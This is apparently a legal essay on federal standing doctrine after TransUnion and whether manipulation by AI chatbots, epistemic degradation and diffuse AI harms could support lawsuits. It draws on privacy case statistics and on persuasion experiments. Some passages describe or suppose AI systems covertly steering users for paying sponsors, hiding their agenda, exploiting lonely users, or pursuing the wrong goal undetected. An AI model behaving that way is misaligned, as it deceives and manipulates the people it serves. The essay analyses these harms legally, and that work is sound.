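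A judge who looks for an older wrong may also overlook the statute's purpose. In 2021 the Sixth Circuit heard a case brought by a man named Ward, who had received voice messages from a debt collector that called itself "NPAS" instead of "NPAS, Inc." He then wrote to a different company with a similar name. The federal law on debt collection prohibits deception, but Ward proposed intrusion upon seclusion as the analogue, and the court found that the messages had not intruded enough. It also held that his confusion was not a concrete harm. Beske concedes that the mistake was minor but argues that the comparison would have come out the same way if the collector had lied about Ward's legal rights. That is correct unless the lie had cost him money. A judge who compared a manipulative chatbot to a nuisance caller might likewise count its messages and never consider how they influenced the user.

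Rules about storing data are even harder to match with an old tort. Schwartz describes a 2016 case in which a cable company had kept personal information that a 1984 statute required it to destroy. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the claim because keeping lawfully obtained information had not traditionally been grounds for a suit. Under the same reasoning, if Congress ordered chatbot companies to delete their records of which pleas work best on each user, a user could not sue a company that kept them unless it also disclosed or used them.

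Schwartz also accuses the Court of bending the rules for litigants it likes, but the evidence for that is mixed. The test can be too vague even if the Court applies it in good faith. Schwartz notes that the Court heard a web designer in 2023 although she had never made a wedding website, while in 2013 it turned away journalists and lawyers who feared government surveillance. But Schwartz also reports that in 2024 the Court unanimously refused to hear doctors who opposed abortion and wanted tighter limits on an abortion drug.

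### Damages before anyone is hurt

In 2003 Congress prohibited shops from printing more than the last five digits of a customer's card number on a receipt. A customer who received an illegal receipt could sue for up to $1,000. President George W. Bush praised the law for stopping identity theft "before it occurs". Since *TransUnion*, nearly every federal court to consider the question has held that these customers have no injury, because the receipt has not yet led to theft.

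Beske uses this law to argue that the Court has confined Congress to remedying harm after it occurs. The Federal Trade Commission can enforce the law but is unlikely to learn what a shop prints on its receipts. The customer sees the violation at once, and the prospect of $1,000 gives her a reason to act. Courts had long accepted this use of fixed damages. The Supreme Court explained in 1899 that copyright law set them because losses are often hard to prove, and as late as 2004 it relied on a privacy statute's text to decide whether the statute required proof of actual damage.

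Beske also disputes Kavanaugh's example of the woman who gets home safely ahead of a reckless driver. The woman knows she has escaped harm once she is home, but a steelworker who breathes benzene, an industrial chemical linked to leukaemia, may wait decades to find out whether he has. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a limit of one part per million on benzene in workplace air. The justices disagreed about whether the workplace safety statute allowed so strict a limit, but all nine looked to Congress's words to decide how much risk was acceptable. After *TransUnion*, Congress could not let a steelworker sue for damages in federal court simply because his employer had exposed him to more benzene than the law allowed.

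That is a real loss of power, though a narrower one than Beske sometimes implies. Congress can still set the limit and have officials fine employers who exceed it, and a worker in imminent danger can still seek an injunction. But Congress cannot use federal damages suits to pay private people to detect a danger that has not yet hurt them, which matters most where officials can't see the violation themselves.

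The defenders' worry about lawsuits for profit is also most serious here. A customer who takes an illegal receipt home and shreds it has faced almost no danger, but a chain of shops may print millions of them. Beske acknowledges that critics of statutory damages have a point about absurd totals, but treats this as a matter for politics. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that an enormous statutory damages award might, in extreme circumstances, violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. A judge who relied on that limit could control the totals more directly, by cutting an excessive award while still hearing the case.

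### What the critics' theories would do for AI harms

Manipulation is the easiest of the three AI harms for the critics to accommodate. Suppose the imagined statute that sets damages at $500 per plea also gave each user of a companion chatbot a personal right not to be manipulated by it. Under Thomas's approach, a lonely man who receives a plea every time he says goodnight could sue without showing that he had lost sleep, money or friends, because the right is his and the chatbot directed its pleas at him. He would still have to prove that the pleas exploited his loneliness and were not ordinary persuasion. That might be difficult, but a federal judge would hear the dispute over whether the company broke the law.

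Kagan would probably reach the same result by deferring to Congress, provided Congress could reasonably believe that such pleas harm users or put them at risk. Citron and Solove already list manipulation as a harm to a person's autonomy. Beske's argument would support compensating users before they become dependent on the chatbot. That argument fits this case well because a user's conversation with a chatbot is as hard for a regulator to observe as a receipt in a customer's pocket.

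Epistemic degradation is different because shared knowledge is more like common land than private property. If a federal law barred AI companies from flooding a town with invented news, the companies would owe that duty to the whole town, so Thomas would require anyone who sued to show special damage. A resident who had merely stopped trusting the school's notices could not show it, but a father might if he ignored a genuine closure notice, drove his daughter to school and lost a morning's pay. Lost pay also satisfies the majority's test, so Thomas's approach would add little here.

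Congress could do better by giving people a narrower right, like the housing tester's right to truthful information. If each person had a right to an honest answer from an AI search tool about public services, a resident who asked about school closures and received an invented article could sue over that answer, but her neighbour, who never asked and now trusts nothing he reads, could not. Kagan's deference might allow somewhat broader claims. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998) the Court let a group of voters sue for information about a lobbying group's donors, even though every other voter lacked it too. But those voters could name the records they wanted, which is harder for someone complaining of a general decline in trust.

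Under Thomas's approach, the small size of each person's loss would not prevent suits over diffuse misalignment harm. Just as a landowner could sue over one footprint, a person could sue over one minute wasted on mail that an AI assistant sent for no purpose of its user's, if a statute gave her a right against such mail. Beske's reasoning would also cover hidden dangers. For example, Congress might want to compensate people who had relied on an AI system for months before its developer discovered that the system was pursuing the wrong goal, even if nobody could yet point to any damage.

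Justices Thomas and Kagan disagreed with the majority about what counts as an injury, but a plaintiff must also trace her injury to the defendant. That is manageable when one assistant sends one identifiable message. If several hundred assistants, built by different companies, each take a few seconds of her day, someone may have violated her rights without her being able to find out whom to sue.

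## How strictly judges apply the resemblance test

Defenders of *TransUnion* expect the comparison with old wrongs to stop judges from following their own reactions, while Chemerinsky expects outcomes to vary with how serious each judge thinks the harm is. Federal judges have now applied the test for more than five years, mostly in privacy cases, so there is some evidence to check these predictions against.

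### Matching elements or matching harms

The Supreme Court requires a close analogue but not an exact duplicate, and the appeals courts disagree about how close the analogue must be. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reads the rule most strictly. In *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection & Management Services* (2022), a debt collector had sent a man's personal information to an outside vendor. The man sued under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act and compared his harm to public disclosure of private facts. One element of that tort is publicity, which means the information must reach the public at large or be substantially certain to. Nothing in the complaint suggested that the man's information would reach the public, so the court found no concrete injury.

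Hua (2026), in *How Close Is Close Enough*, calls the *Hunstein* approach an "element-for-element" test and contrasts it with a looser approach in three other circuits. In *Barclift v. Keystone Credit Services* (2024), the Third Circuit declined to follow *Hunstein* and compared the kind of harm instead. In *Garey v. James S. Farrin* (2022), the Fourth Circuit let people sue under a federal law on drivers' records because the law protects their right to be let alone. It told judges to look at the types of harm the common law protected against, not the exact point at which the common law allowed a suit. In *Salazar v. National Basketball Association* (2024), the Second Circuit heard the claim of a man who said the league's website had passed his video-viewing data to another company, without requiring him to plead every element of the corresponding common-law tort.

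Suppose a companion-chatbot company sends one user's confession to a single advertising firm. The user would probably lose in the Eleventh Circuit, because one firm is not the public, but the Second Circuit would probably hear the claim. The outcome in the Third Circuit is harder to predict. *Barclift* also involved a debt collector and an outside vendor, and the plaintiff there lost too, even under the looser test. The court reasoned that a disclosure that stays private is unlikely to humiliate anyone, so the lack of publicity also meant that the plaintiff had not suffered the traditional kind of harm.

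Rakoff made a similar point for the Ninth Circuit in *Popa*, the case about tracking software on a pet-supplies website. He described the split, declined to take a side, and observed that every circuit compares the plaintiff's harm in detail with a specific tort. That seems right, so the formulas differ less than their names suggest.

Judges differ most over whether the harm must match a traditional one in degree as well as in kind. In a 2024 case that Hua describes, a woman received a letter from a debt collector she had asked to contact her by e-mail. A federal judge in Oklahoma held that one unwanted letter was the same kind of harm as intrusion upon seclusion, though far too mild to win a claim for that tort. The court in *Popa* accepted in principle that many courts require a match only in kind. But it dismissed the suit because Popa had shown nothing remotely similar to the "highly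 offensive" intrusions of the common law, and offensiveness is largely a matter of degree.

A circuit that states the test generously can still apply it strictly. A South Carolina statute forbids websites to ask for six or more digits of a person's Social Security number unless they also require a password or something similar. After a data breach at the credit agency Equifax, its subsidiary TrustedID asked people to enter six digits, without a password, to find out whether the breach had affected them. A year after *Garey*, the Fourth Circuit called this "certainly odd" but found no concrete injury.

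Trial judges in the same state can disagree as well. In 2023 a federal judge in San Diego dismissed a suit against JetBlue over software that recorded visitors' activity on its website, reasoning that information about flight prices is not personal. Later that year a federal judge in northern California let a similar suit against Disney go ahead, treating the pages people viewed and the searches they ran as personal enough. Both plaintiffs sued under the California Invasion of Privacy Act. The facts were not identical, but a lawyer could not have confidently predicted either result.

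### 579 rulings

Hua, a recent Harvard law graduate, measured how often plaintiffs pass the test. Hua read 824 federal opinions and orders from 2018 to 2024, found through two database searches, and kept the 579 that concerned data privacy, included a claim under a statute, and had survived any appeal. Hua counted a ruling as a success if the judge found a concrete injury for at least some of the plaintiffs or claims. Plaintiffs succeeded in 142 of 224 rulings (63.4 percent) before *TransUnion* and in 202 of 355 (56.9 percent) afterwards.

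This fall of 6.5 percentage points is smaller than the early warnings about *TransUnion* implied, and chance could explain it. If the true success rate had stayed at the overall average of 59.4 percent, the standard error of the difference between two groups of this size would be

√(0.594 × 0.406 × (1/224 + 1/355)) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 points. Dividing 6.5 by 4.2 gives a z-score of about 1.55, and the usual 5 percent threshold is 1.96. Put another way, a gap this large would turn up about one time in eight even if nothing had changed. Hua's year-by-year table places three rulings in the earlier period that the main count places in the later one, which raises z to about 1.76, still short of the threshold. None of this proves that *TransUnion* had no effect. The same figures are compatible with a fall of almost 15 points or with a very small rise.

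The success rate varied more from year to year. In 2022, the first full year after *TransUnion*, plaintiffs succeeded in 47 of 99 rulings. The rate rose to 56 percent in 2023 and then to 63 percent in 2024, its level before the decision. Hua suggests that judges first read the decision strictly and that plaintiffs' lawyers then learned to write better complaints. Lawyers may also have stopped bringing their weakest cases to federal court, which would raise the success rate even if the rule were no easier to satisfy.

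### Debt collectors account for the fall

Outcomes changed far more in suits against debt collectors than in other cases. Plaintiffs who sued under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act showed a concrete injury in 23 of 32 rulings (72 percent) before *TransUnion* and in 24 of 98 (24 percent) afterwards. The drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance (z-score of about 4.8). These cases also grew from a seventh of the sample to more than a quarter, which lowered the overall average.

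Without rulings under the statute with the largest decline, the success rate rose from 119 of 192 rulings (62 percent) to 178 of 257 (69 percent), which is not statistically significant either (z is about 1.6). The overall decline therefore comes from one group of cases and not from a general tightening across privacy law, although removing that statute after seeing the results was bound to make the remainder look better.

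The same subtraction changes the results for individual circuits. The figures below include the trial courts in each circuit, and "before" and "after" mean before and after the *TransUnion* decision.

| Circuit | All rulings, before | All rulings, after | Without debt collection, before | Without debt collection, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 7 of 7 (100%) | 15 of 36 (42%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 14 of 19 (74%) |
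| Third | 24 of 37 (65%) | 19 of 45 (42%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Fourth | 11 of 15 (73%) | 11 of 26 (42%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Seventh | 20 of 36 (56%) | 21 of 52 (40%) | 18 of 32 (56%) | 19 of 33 (58%) |
| Ninth | 29 of 50 (58%) | 58 of 81 (72%) | 27 of 46 (59%) | 55 of 76 (72%) |
| Eleventh | 17 of 32 (53%) | 16 of 26 (62%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |

(Hua's circuit-level count leaves out two early debt-collection rulings, so one or two of the "before" figures in the fourth column may be slightly off.)

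Hua finds it interesting that success rates rose in the Eleventh Circuit, which has the strictest formula, and fell in the Second, Third and Fourth, which have looser ones. Debt-collection cases explain part of this. Without them, the declines in the Third and Seventh disappear, and the Second's looks much smaller. The Eleventh still does better than the Third. With groups this small, a couple of rulings can move a percentage by ten points, so I wouldn't rank the circuits on these numbers.

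Results vary more by statute. Plaintiffs showed a concrete injury in all 10 later rulings under the Video Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the disclosure of what people watch, and in 11 of 12 under California's Consumer Privacy Act, which lets people sue only after someone has taken or disclosed their data. Under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretap law, they succeeded in 8 of 9 earlier rulings but 22 of 35 later ones. Their success rate rose from 47 to 60 percent under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the statute at issue in *TransUnion*. Plaintiffs do best where the statute covers something close to an old privacy tort, as the defenders would hope.

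The debt-collection figures may nevertheless be the most relevant to manipulation. Most privacy statutes govern what a company does with information, while the debt-collection law also governs how a company talks to people, including whether it deceives or harasses them. A statute on chatbots that plead with users would also govern how a company talks to people. If judges treated the two laws alike, the debt-collection success rate of one in four would be a better guide than the 69 percent for everything else.

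In the debt-collection cases, results varied greatly with the traditional harm the plaintiff chose as an analogue. After *TransUnion*, plaintiffs who relied on disclosure succeeded in 1 of 42 rulings, and those who relied on intrusion upon seclusion succeeded in 14 of 28. Only 6 rulings involved fraudulent misrepresentation, the closest match for deception, and plaintiffs succeeded in 2. Hua concludes that choosing the right analogue is important. It probably is, but the facts of a case limit the choice. A plaintiff whose only complaint is that a collector used an outside vendor can't easily claim intrusion, so those who lost relying on disclosure might have lost with any analogue.

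### What the counts leave out

A success rate counts only cases that reach a ruling, so it omits people whose lawyers told them not to sue, people who sued in state court, and people who settled before a judge considered their injury. If *TransUnion* discouraged thousands of weak or novel claims, the rate among the remaining cases could stay level. The increase from 224 rulings to 355 doesn't rule this out, because new privacy statutes took effect during the period, and because Hua searched for opinions that discuss standing, a topic judges had more reason to address after 2021.

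In some cases in the sample, the parties also swap their usual arguments. When a defendant moves a case from state to federal court, the plaintiff may try to send it back by arguing that she has no concrete injury, while the defendant argues that she does. Hua warns that these cases may skew the results.

Hua's "before" period begins in 2018, when judges had already been applying *Spokeo* for two years, so the comparison measures only what *TransUnion* added. In an earlier study that Hua cites, covering 2000 to 2020, Christopher Muhawe and Masooda Bashir found that the share of data-privacy cases in which district courts found standing fell from 45 to 37.5 percent after *Spokeo*, a statistically significant drop. In another study, Noelle Wilson and Amanda Reid found that 60 percent of plaintiffs claiming intangible harm from data breaches between 2021 and 2023 established an injury. The three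 studies used different methods to select cases, so their success rates can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that some of the tightening came before *TransUnion*.

Hua's sample also ends before *Popa*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2025. More of the sampled rulings came from that circuit than from any other, and its courts have since become less receptive to such claims. Inside Class Actions' *Sensitive Search Terms Not Enough to Establish Article III Standing Under Popa* (2026) describes a man who alleged that the publisher Dotdash had told advertisers about his searches, including one on sexually transmitted infections. The judge held that this was not "highly offensive" enough. According to Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026), another California judge dismissed a suit alleging that food banks' websites had sent Meta the plaintiffs'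 addresses and revealed that they intended to seek food aid. That judge also found that the plaintiffs had consented.

*Popa* did not require these two dismissals. Rakoff had suggested that tracking might be offensive if it involved sensitive medical or financial information, and a search about a sexually transmitted infection seems to qualify. The dismissals support Chemerinsky's prediction better than Hua's averages do, because they depended on how offensive a judge thought an ordinary person would find the disclosure.

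### What Gemini could have read

Judges have started to apply the test to AI products. In *Thele v. Google*, two users complained that Google had turned on its Gemini AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default, after previously asking users to opt in. They said Gemini tracked their private communications and "could have" picked up financial, medical or employment details. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that Judge Noel Wise dismissed the suit in July 2026, finding that the users had failed to show that Gemini had harmed them.

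Wen, writing on a blog by lawyers who defend companies, explains that the users had not identified any personal data that Gemini had accessed or used. The users also could not get an injunction, because they could remove the risk by turning the feature off. The ruling may not be final, since the judge allowed them to amend their complaint (MLex, *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge*, 2026).

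A different judge in the same federal district had taken a seemingly opposite view in February 2025. In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers alleged that Google's AI tools had transcribed their phone calls. The judge let the case continue because Google was technically capable of using the calls to train its models, whether or not it had done so. Aiello argues in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that *Ambriz* and *Popa* set incompatible standards, the first based on what a technology could do and the second on what it did, and that the Ninth Circuit will have to choose between them.

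The conflict is less direct than that, and both decisions can be correct. *Ambriz* decided whether the customers had stated a claim under the California wiretap law, while *Popa* decided whether a plaintiff had standing. A company might break the wiretap law by having the capability, but a federal court might still be unable to hear a claim from a customer whom the capability had not affected. Aiello recognises this and says it would make the *Ambriz* approach unenforceable in federal court.

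Even that may go too far, because the facts of *Ambriz* are stronger than those of *Thele*. The *Ambriz* customers alleged that software had transcribed particular calls, which is close to a stranger listening on the line. They relied on Google's capability only to show what it might do with the calls afterward. The Gemini users in *Thele* could not identify any message that the system had read.

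These plaintiffs struggled partly because they lacked evidence. A user generally can't see what an AI system has done with her mailbox, and if a judge dismisses her case at the start, she also loses the chance to make the company hand over its records. A person who complains that a chatbot pleaded with her is in a better position, because she can produce the conversation.

### Scraped articles

Publishers suing over training data have met the same obstacle. In *Raw Story Media v. OpenAI* (2024), news sites sued under a part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that protects copyright information attached to a work, such as the author's name. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claim because the publishers had not plausibly alleged any "actual adverse effects". The judge found no close historical analogue for an injury that involved no economic loss, dissemination of the work or other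 consequence.

Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, want to extend this reasoning to another part of the Act, which forbids bypassing technical barriers such as paywalls and logins. All three are lawyers at Gibson Dunn, and they recommend the argument to defendants as a way to end cases before the expensive exchange of technical evidence. They point out that the Ninth Circuit has described protection against mere access as a new right, distinct from a copyright owner's traditional rights. If the right is new, they argue, a publisher will struggle to show that violating it resembles a traditional harm.

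They acknowledge that no court has squarely decided the point for AI scraping. One reasonable answer is that a program that gets past a paywall somewhat resembles a trespasser, whom a landowner could sue without proving damage. Popa mentioned trespass too, but Rakoff gave it little weight because she never said what property of hers Microsoft had invaded, and the software seemed to run on the shop's website. A publisher whose own site was scraped would not have that problem. A judge could still find that entering a website is too different from entering land. *Raw Story* is a single trial-court ruling, which other judges are free to reject.

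### The candidate who would have won anyway

While trial judges were dismissing these suits, the Supreme Court decided a standing case, *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), with little attention to history. Illinois counts postal ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day if voters posted them in time. Michael Bost, a congressman, sued to stop this. He had won his previous election with 75 percent of the vote, and the lower courts held that he lacked standing. Five Supreme Court justices disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a candidate has a personal stake in the rules for counting votes, even if those rules don't change the result. He compared Bost to a runner in a 100-metre race that the organisers unexpectedly extend to 105 metres.

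Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Kagan, agreed that Bost could sue, but only because his campaign would spend money monitoring the late count. Citing *TransUnion*, Barrett objected that the majority made "no attempt to demonstrate" that facing a changed counting rule is a traditionally recognised harm. Oddly, Kagan joined this objection although she had dissented from *TransUnion*, and Kavanaugh, who wrote *TransUnion*, joined the majority opinion that skipped the historical comparison.

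In *Standing in and after Bost*, Re argues that the *Bost* majority ignored the resemblance test or at most paid it lip service. The majority mentioned a traditional harm only once, in a sentence about reputation, and did not require any equivalent of publication, which had been decisive in *TransUnion*. Re thinks the Court may be softening the test, as it recently did with a similar historical test for gun laws.

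Vladeck concludes that the Court tends to find standing when it sympathizes with the plaintiff, and that it now treats candidates more generously than legislators. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with Justice Sotomayor, argued that every voter shares the interest in a fair election, so Bost's complaint should have failed as a generalized grievance.

Re is right that the reasoning in *Bost* is hard to reconcile with *TransUnion*, but *Bost* is unlikely to help anyone who sues an AI company. The majority cited *TransUnion* with approval and said that it was addressing only candidates who challenge rules for counting votes. The food-bank and Gemini cases were both dismissed after *Bost*, so the decision has not led California trial judges in general to apply the resemblance test less strictly. A plaintiff could still quote the opinion to show that the Court does not always require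 resemblance to an old tort, particularly if her complaint concerned the fairness of a process she was taking part in.

### Straps that might corrode

Lower courts have begun to enforce *TransUnion*'s other rule, which bars damages for a risk that has not materialised. In the Ninth Circuit's *Salhotra v. Simpson Manufacturing Company* (2026), homeowners sued the maker of metal connectors in their houses, including hurricane straps, alleging that the metal would corrode too early. The court said their allegations that some parts had already failed were too vague, and all three judges held that the homeowners could not seek damages for a "mere risk of future harm".

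Horvitz & Levy's *Salhotra v. Simpson Strong-Tie* (2026) says that the Ninth Circuit was adopting this language from *TransUnion* for the first time. Horvitz & Levy won the case, and it credits the lawyers Caldwell and Batalden, who call the rule underused. The Ninth Circuit (2025) had already applied the principle in a data breach case, where it refused to let people seek damages for the risk that someone might steal their identities. The *Salhotra* decision is unpublished and does not bind later panels, so it is better evidence of how judges are thinking than of a change in the law.

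The same rule would stop an AI company's customers from collecting damages for danger alone. But they might be able to argue that they overpaid, a theory the court in *Salhotra* rejected only because the homeowners had not properly alleged it. A customer who can show that she paid more for an AI system than the flawed version was worth has lost money, and she does not need a historical analogue for that loss. People who never bought the system, such as those who receive unwanted e-mail from an AI assistant, could not make that argument.

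The Ninth Circuit has also applied *TransUnion* at an earlier stage of class actions. *Healy v. Milliman* concerned insurance reports that allegedly contained other people's medical records. According to National Law Review, the court extended *TransUnion*'s reasoning to absent class members at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. Lawyers who bring a class action over an AI product may therefore have to gather evidence about thousands of users well before trial.

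### A newsletter subscriber at the Supreme Court

In its next privacy ruling, the Supreme Court will probably say little about how strictly judges should apply the resemblance test. The case is a suit against Paramount by Michael Salazar, who is also the plaintiff in the basketball case. It concerns the Video Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1988, a year after a video-shop clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 films rented by Robert Bork, a nominee to the Court. Salazar subscribed to an online newsletter from Paramount's sports website and says the company told Facebook which videos he watched there (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*).

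The Act protects a "consumer", meaning someone who rents, buys or subscribes to goods or services from a video provider. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take on Definition of Consumer Under VPPA* explains that the Court agreed to decide whether the definition covers all of a provider's goods and services or only the audiovisual ones. The Sixth Circuit had ruled against Salazar because a newsletter is not audiovisual. Kunzelman reports that at the argument on October 14, 2026, Kagan told Paramount's lawyer that companies could simply ask for consent or "stop selling people's private information". The Court had not ruled by the end of that month, according to the advocacy group People Power United (2026).

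Neither a narrow nor a broad reading would change the resemblance test, but a narrow one would shrink the group of people who can sue under the statute with the best standing record in Hua's sample. If the justices decide the case without discussing standing, lower courts could infer that they saw no problem with it, but judges give little weight to that kind of silence. The Ninth Circuit held in 2017 that every disclosure of someone's viewing history causes a concrete injury, but it has hinted that it might look at the video statute again. In *Popa*, Rakoff wrote that "perhaps we might analyze that statute differently today".

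## Whether manipulation by AI resembles a harm courts already recognise

The case for a traditional counterpart is stronger for manipulation than for epistemic degradation or diffuse misalignment harm, because courts have long heard claims from people who made a bad decision after someone tricked or pressured them. A hypothetical federal statute can test how far the similarity extends. The statute bans covert AI persuasion, in which a company secretly instructs its AI system to steer users towards something, and lets each targeted user sue for $1,000.

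A company breaks this law through an assistant that millions of people consult about everyday matters. A manufacturer has paid the company to have the assistant promote a $180 air purifier, and a landlords' association has paid it to have the assistant argue against a rent-control measure on the local ballot. One user, the buyer, orders the purifier. Another, the voter, turns against rent control and loses nothing. A third, the unmoved user, gets the same hints about both and ignores them.

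### Sponsored books and basic income

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a situation close to the buyer's case. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to push them. In another group, where the researchers also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book, but only 14.6 percent reported noticing any bias.

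Covert persuasion works far less well on political opinions, at least when the chatbot has to wait for a relevant conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks it argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Those users' views moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), or about 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other users' views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users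 it was told to persuade never saw a mention.

AI can openly persuade people by text more effectively than expert humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. The AI systems still moved people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

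Changes in people's opinions are a poor guide to what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but that its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were not correlated. A court therefore cannot infer from the number of people whose opinions an AI system changed how many of them spent money or did anything else they could sue over.

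These experiments show that researchers can measure AI persuasion, but persuasion is not always manipulation. Sunstein points out in *Defining Manipulation* (2025) that someone who gives a car buyer good reasons to choose a model is not manipulating her. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while the human debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The systems seem to have won by supplying more information faster, and someone who changes her mind after reading a lot of relevant facts has used her judgment.

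The imagined statute avoids some of this difficulty by prohibiting only covert persuasion. A user who doesn't know that a landlords' association paid for the arguments lacks a fact that would help her weigh them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they learned that it was trying to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues got a weaker result with shoppers. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, down from 61.2 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. Learning about a hidden sponsor may matter more to people deciding on a policy than to people choosing a novel.

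### True statements and a hidden sponsor

Fraud is the obvious analogue. The plaintiff must show that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important and meant her to rely on it. She must also show that she reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A company that uses its AI assistant to secretly promote a purifier intends users to rely on the assistant's advice, and a user who buys the purifier because of that advice has relied on it. But everything the assistant tells her about the purifier may be true, so she may be unable to show a false statement.

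In *Manipulation as Theft*, Sunstein warns that even the worst manipulation "may not count as fraud or deception". But Posner (2016) argues in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation* that common-law courts have always treated manipulation as wrongful, as "an indirect form of fraud". The law on concealment gives Posner's view some support. A person can commit fraud by telling a half-truth, or by staying silent when he has a duty to speak. An agent who secretly takes a commission from the other side must usually give it up, even if his client got a good deal.

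That last rule fits the hidden sponsor well, but it applies to people such as brokers and trustees, who owe their clients loyalty. A judge would have to decide that an AI assistant's provider owes its users similar loyalty. If the assistant tells the buyer that it chose the purifier only to suit her needs, she has an easier case, because that statement is false.

### Forty hours without sleep

The doctrine of undue influence lets a person cancel a contract, gift or will that someone obtained by unfair persuasion, even if the persuader didn't lie. The persuader must have had power over the person, or the person must have had good reason to trust the persuader to look after his interests.

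A California case from 1966, *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, shows how the doctrine of undue influence works. Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, had gone about 40 hours without sleep while the police arrested, questioned and booked him. His principal and the district superintendent then came to his flat and urged him to resign at once, warning that the district would otherwise dismiss him and publicise the arrest. He signed the resignation, but asked for his job back after a court dismissed the criminal charges. The appeals court found no fraud or duress in his complaint but let him try to cancel the resignation for undue influence. The warning signs it listed included an unusual time or place, a demand to decide immediately and the absence of anyone independent to consult.

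When a companion chatbot sends a lonely man pleas at two in the morning to upgrade his subscription, several of these signs are present. The doctrine covers pressure that overcomes a person's judgment, so it is the closest match to manipulation among the old wrongs. It also doesn't require a bad bargain, and Odorizzi did not have to show that resigning had left him worse off than staying would have.

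The buyer's claim is weaker than the lonely man's, because an assistant that mentions a purifier while answering a question about dust has no special power over her. The traditional remedy is to undo a transaction, which doesn't help the voter because he has not signed or given away anything.

### Distress that never comes

To win a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, a plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous, that the defendant meant to cause severe distress or recklessly ignored the risk, and that the conduct caused severe distress. Judges are more likely to find conduct outrageous when the defendant knowingly exploited a plaintiff's particular weakness. When a user has confided in a chatbot for months, the chatbot has plenty of information about that user's weaknesses.

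Distress is usually the missing element. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical dilemmas with an AI system. In the emotional dilemmas, such as conflicts with other people, participants switched towards a harmful way of coping in 42.3 percent of cases after talking to a system with a hidden agenda, compared with 12.8 percent after talking to a neutral one. Yet 86.4 percent of the people who discussed these dilemmas with the manipulative system called it helpful, about the same as for the neutral one. The participants faced no real consequences, so the experiment may overstate how easily people accept bad advice, but it suggests that people can be manipulated by a system and still find it helpful.

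Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2*, offers two ways round this for privacy harms. A judge could ask how much distress a reasonable person would have suffered, whatever the plaintiff felt, or treat the exploitation as an insult to the plaintiff's dignity. Cofone notes that the European Court of Human Rights has awarded compensation for intangible harm in about two-thirds of the privacy cases where it found a violation, with an average award of €16,000.

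These methods would help a judge set damages for manipulation, but the Supreme Court in *TransUnion* asked whether there was any harm to compensate. It awarded nothing to the 6,332 people who had not shown that they knew about the false alerts, even though a reasonable person would have been upset to learn of them. A federal judge would probably want the buyer to testify that she was actually distressed.

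### Five messages from a phone company

Intrusion upon seclusion is the only one of these wrongs that does not require the plaintiff to have reacted. The defendant must intentionally intrude on someone's solitude or private affairs in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A peeping neighbour is liable even if he learns nothing and tells nobody.

Federal judges have extended this analogue to some fairly small annoyances. In *Gadelhak v. AT&T Services* (2020), a man who was not an AT&T customer received five unwanted text messages from the company. Amy Coney Barrett, then a judge on the Seventh Circuit, held that he had standing to sue under a federal law on automated calls. She accepted that a few texts might be too minor to win a common-law claim but found that they caused the same kind of harm as an intrusion.

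The man in *Gadelhak* had not invited the messages, whereas people choose to open an AI assistant, and the buyer asked it about dust. She could reply that she agreed to talk to an adviser, not a purifier salesman, much as a householder who lets in a meter reader has not agreed to let in a burglar dressed as one. That is a fair argument about consent, but a sales pitch in answer to her own question still seems less offensive than a stranger entering her home.

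The strongest intrusion claims would involve a system that uses details of someone's private life against her. If a user tells a chatbot that her sister died of asthma, and the chatbot later brings up the sister to sell her an air purifier, a judge could find that highly offensive even though the user volunteered the information.

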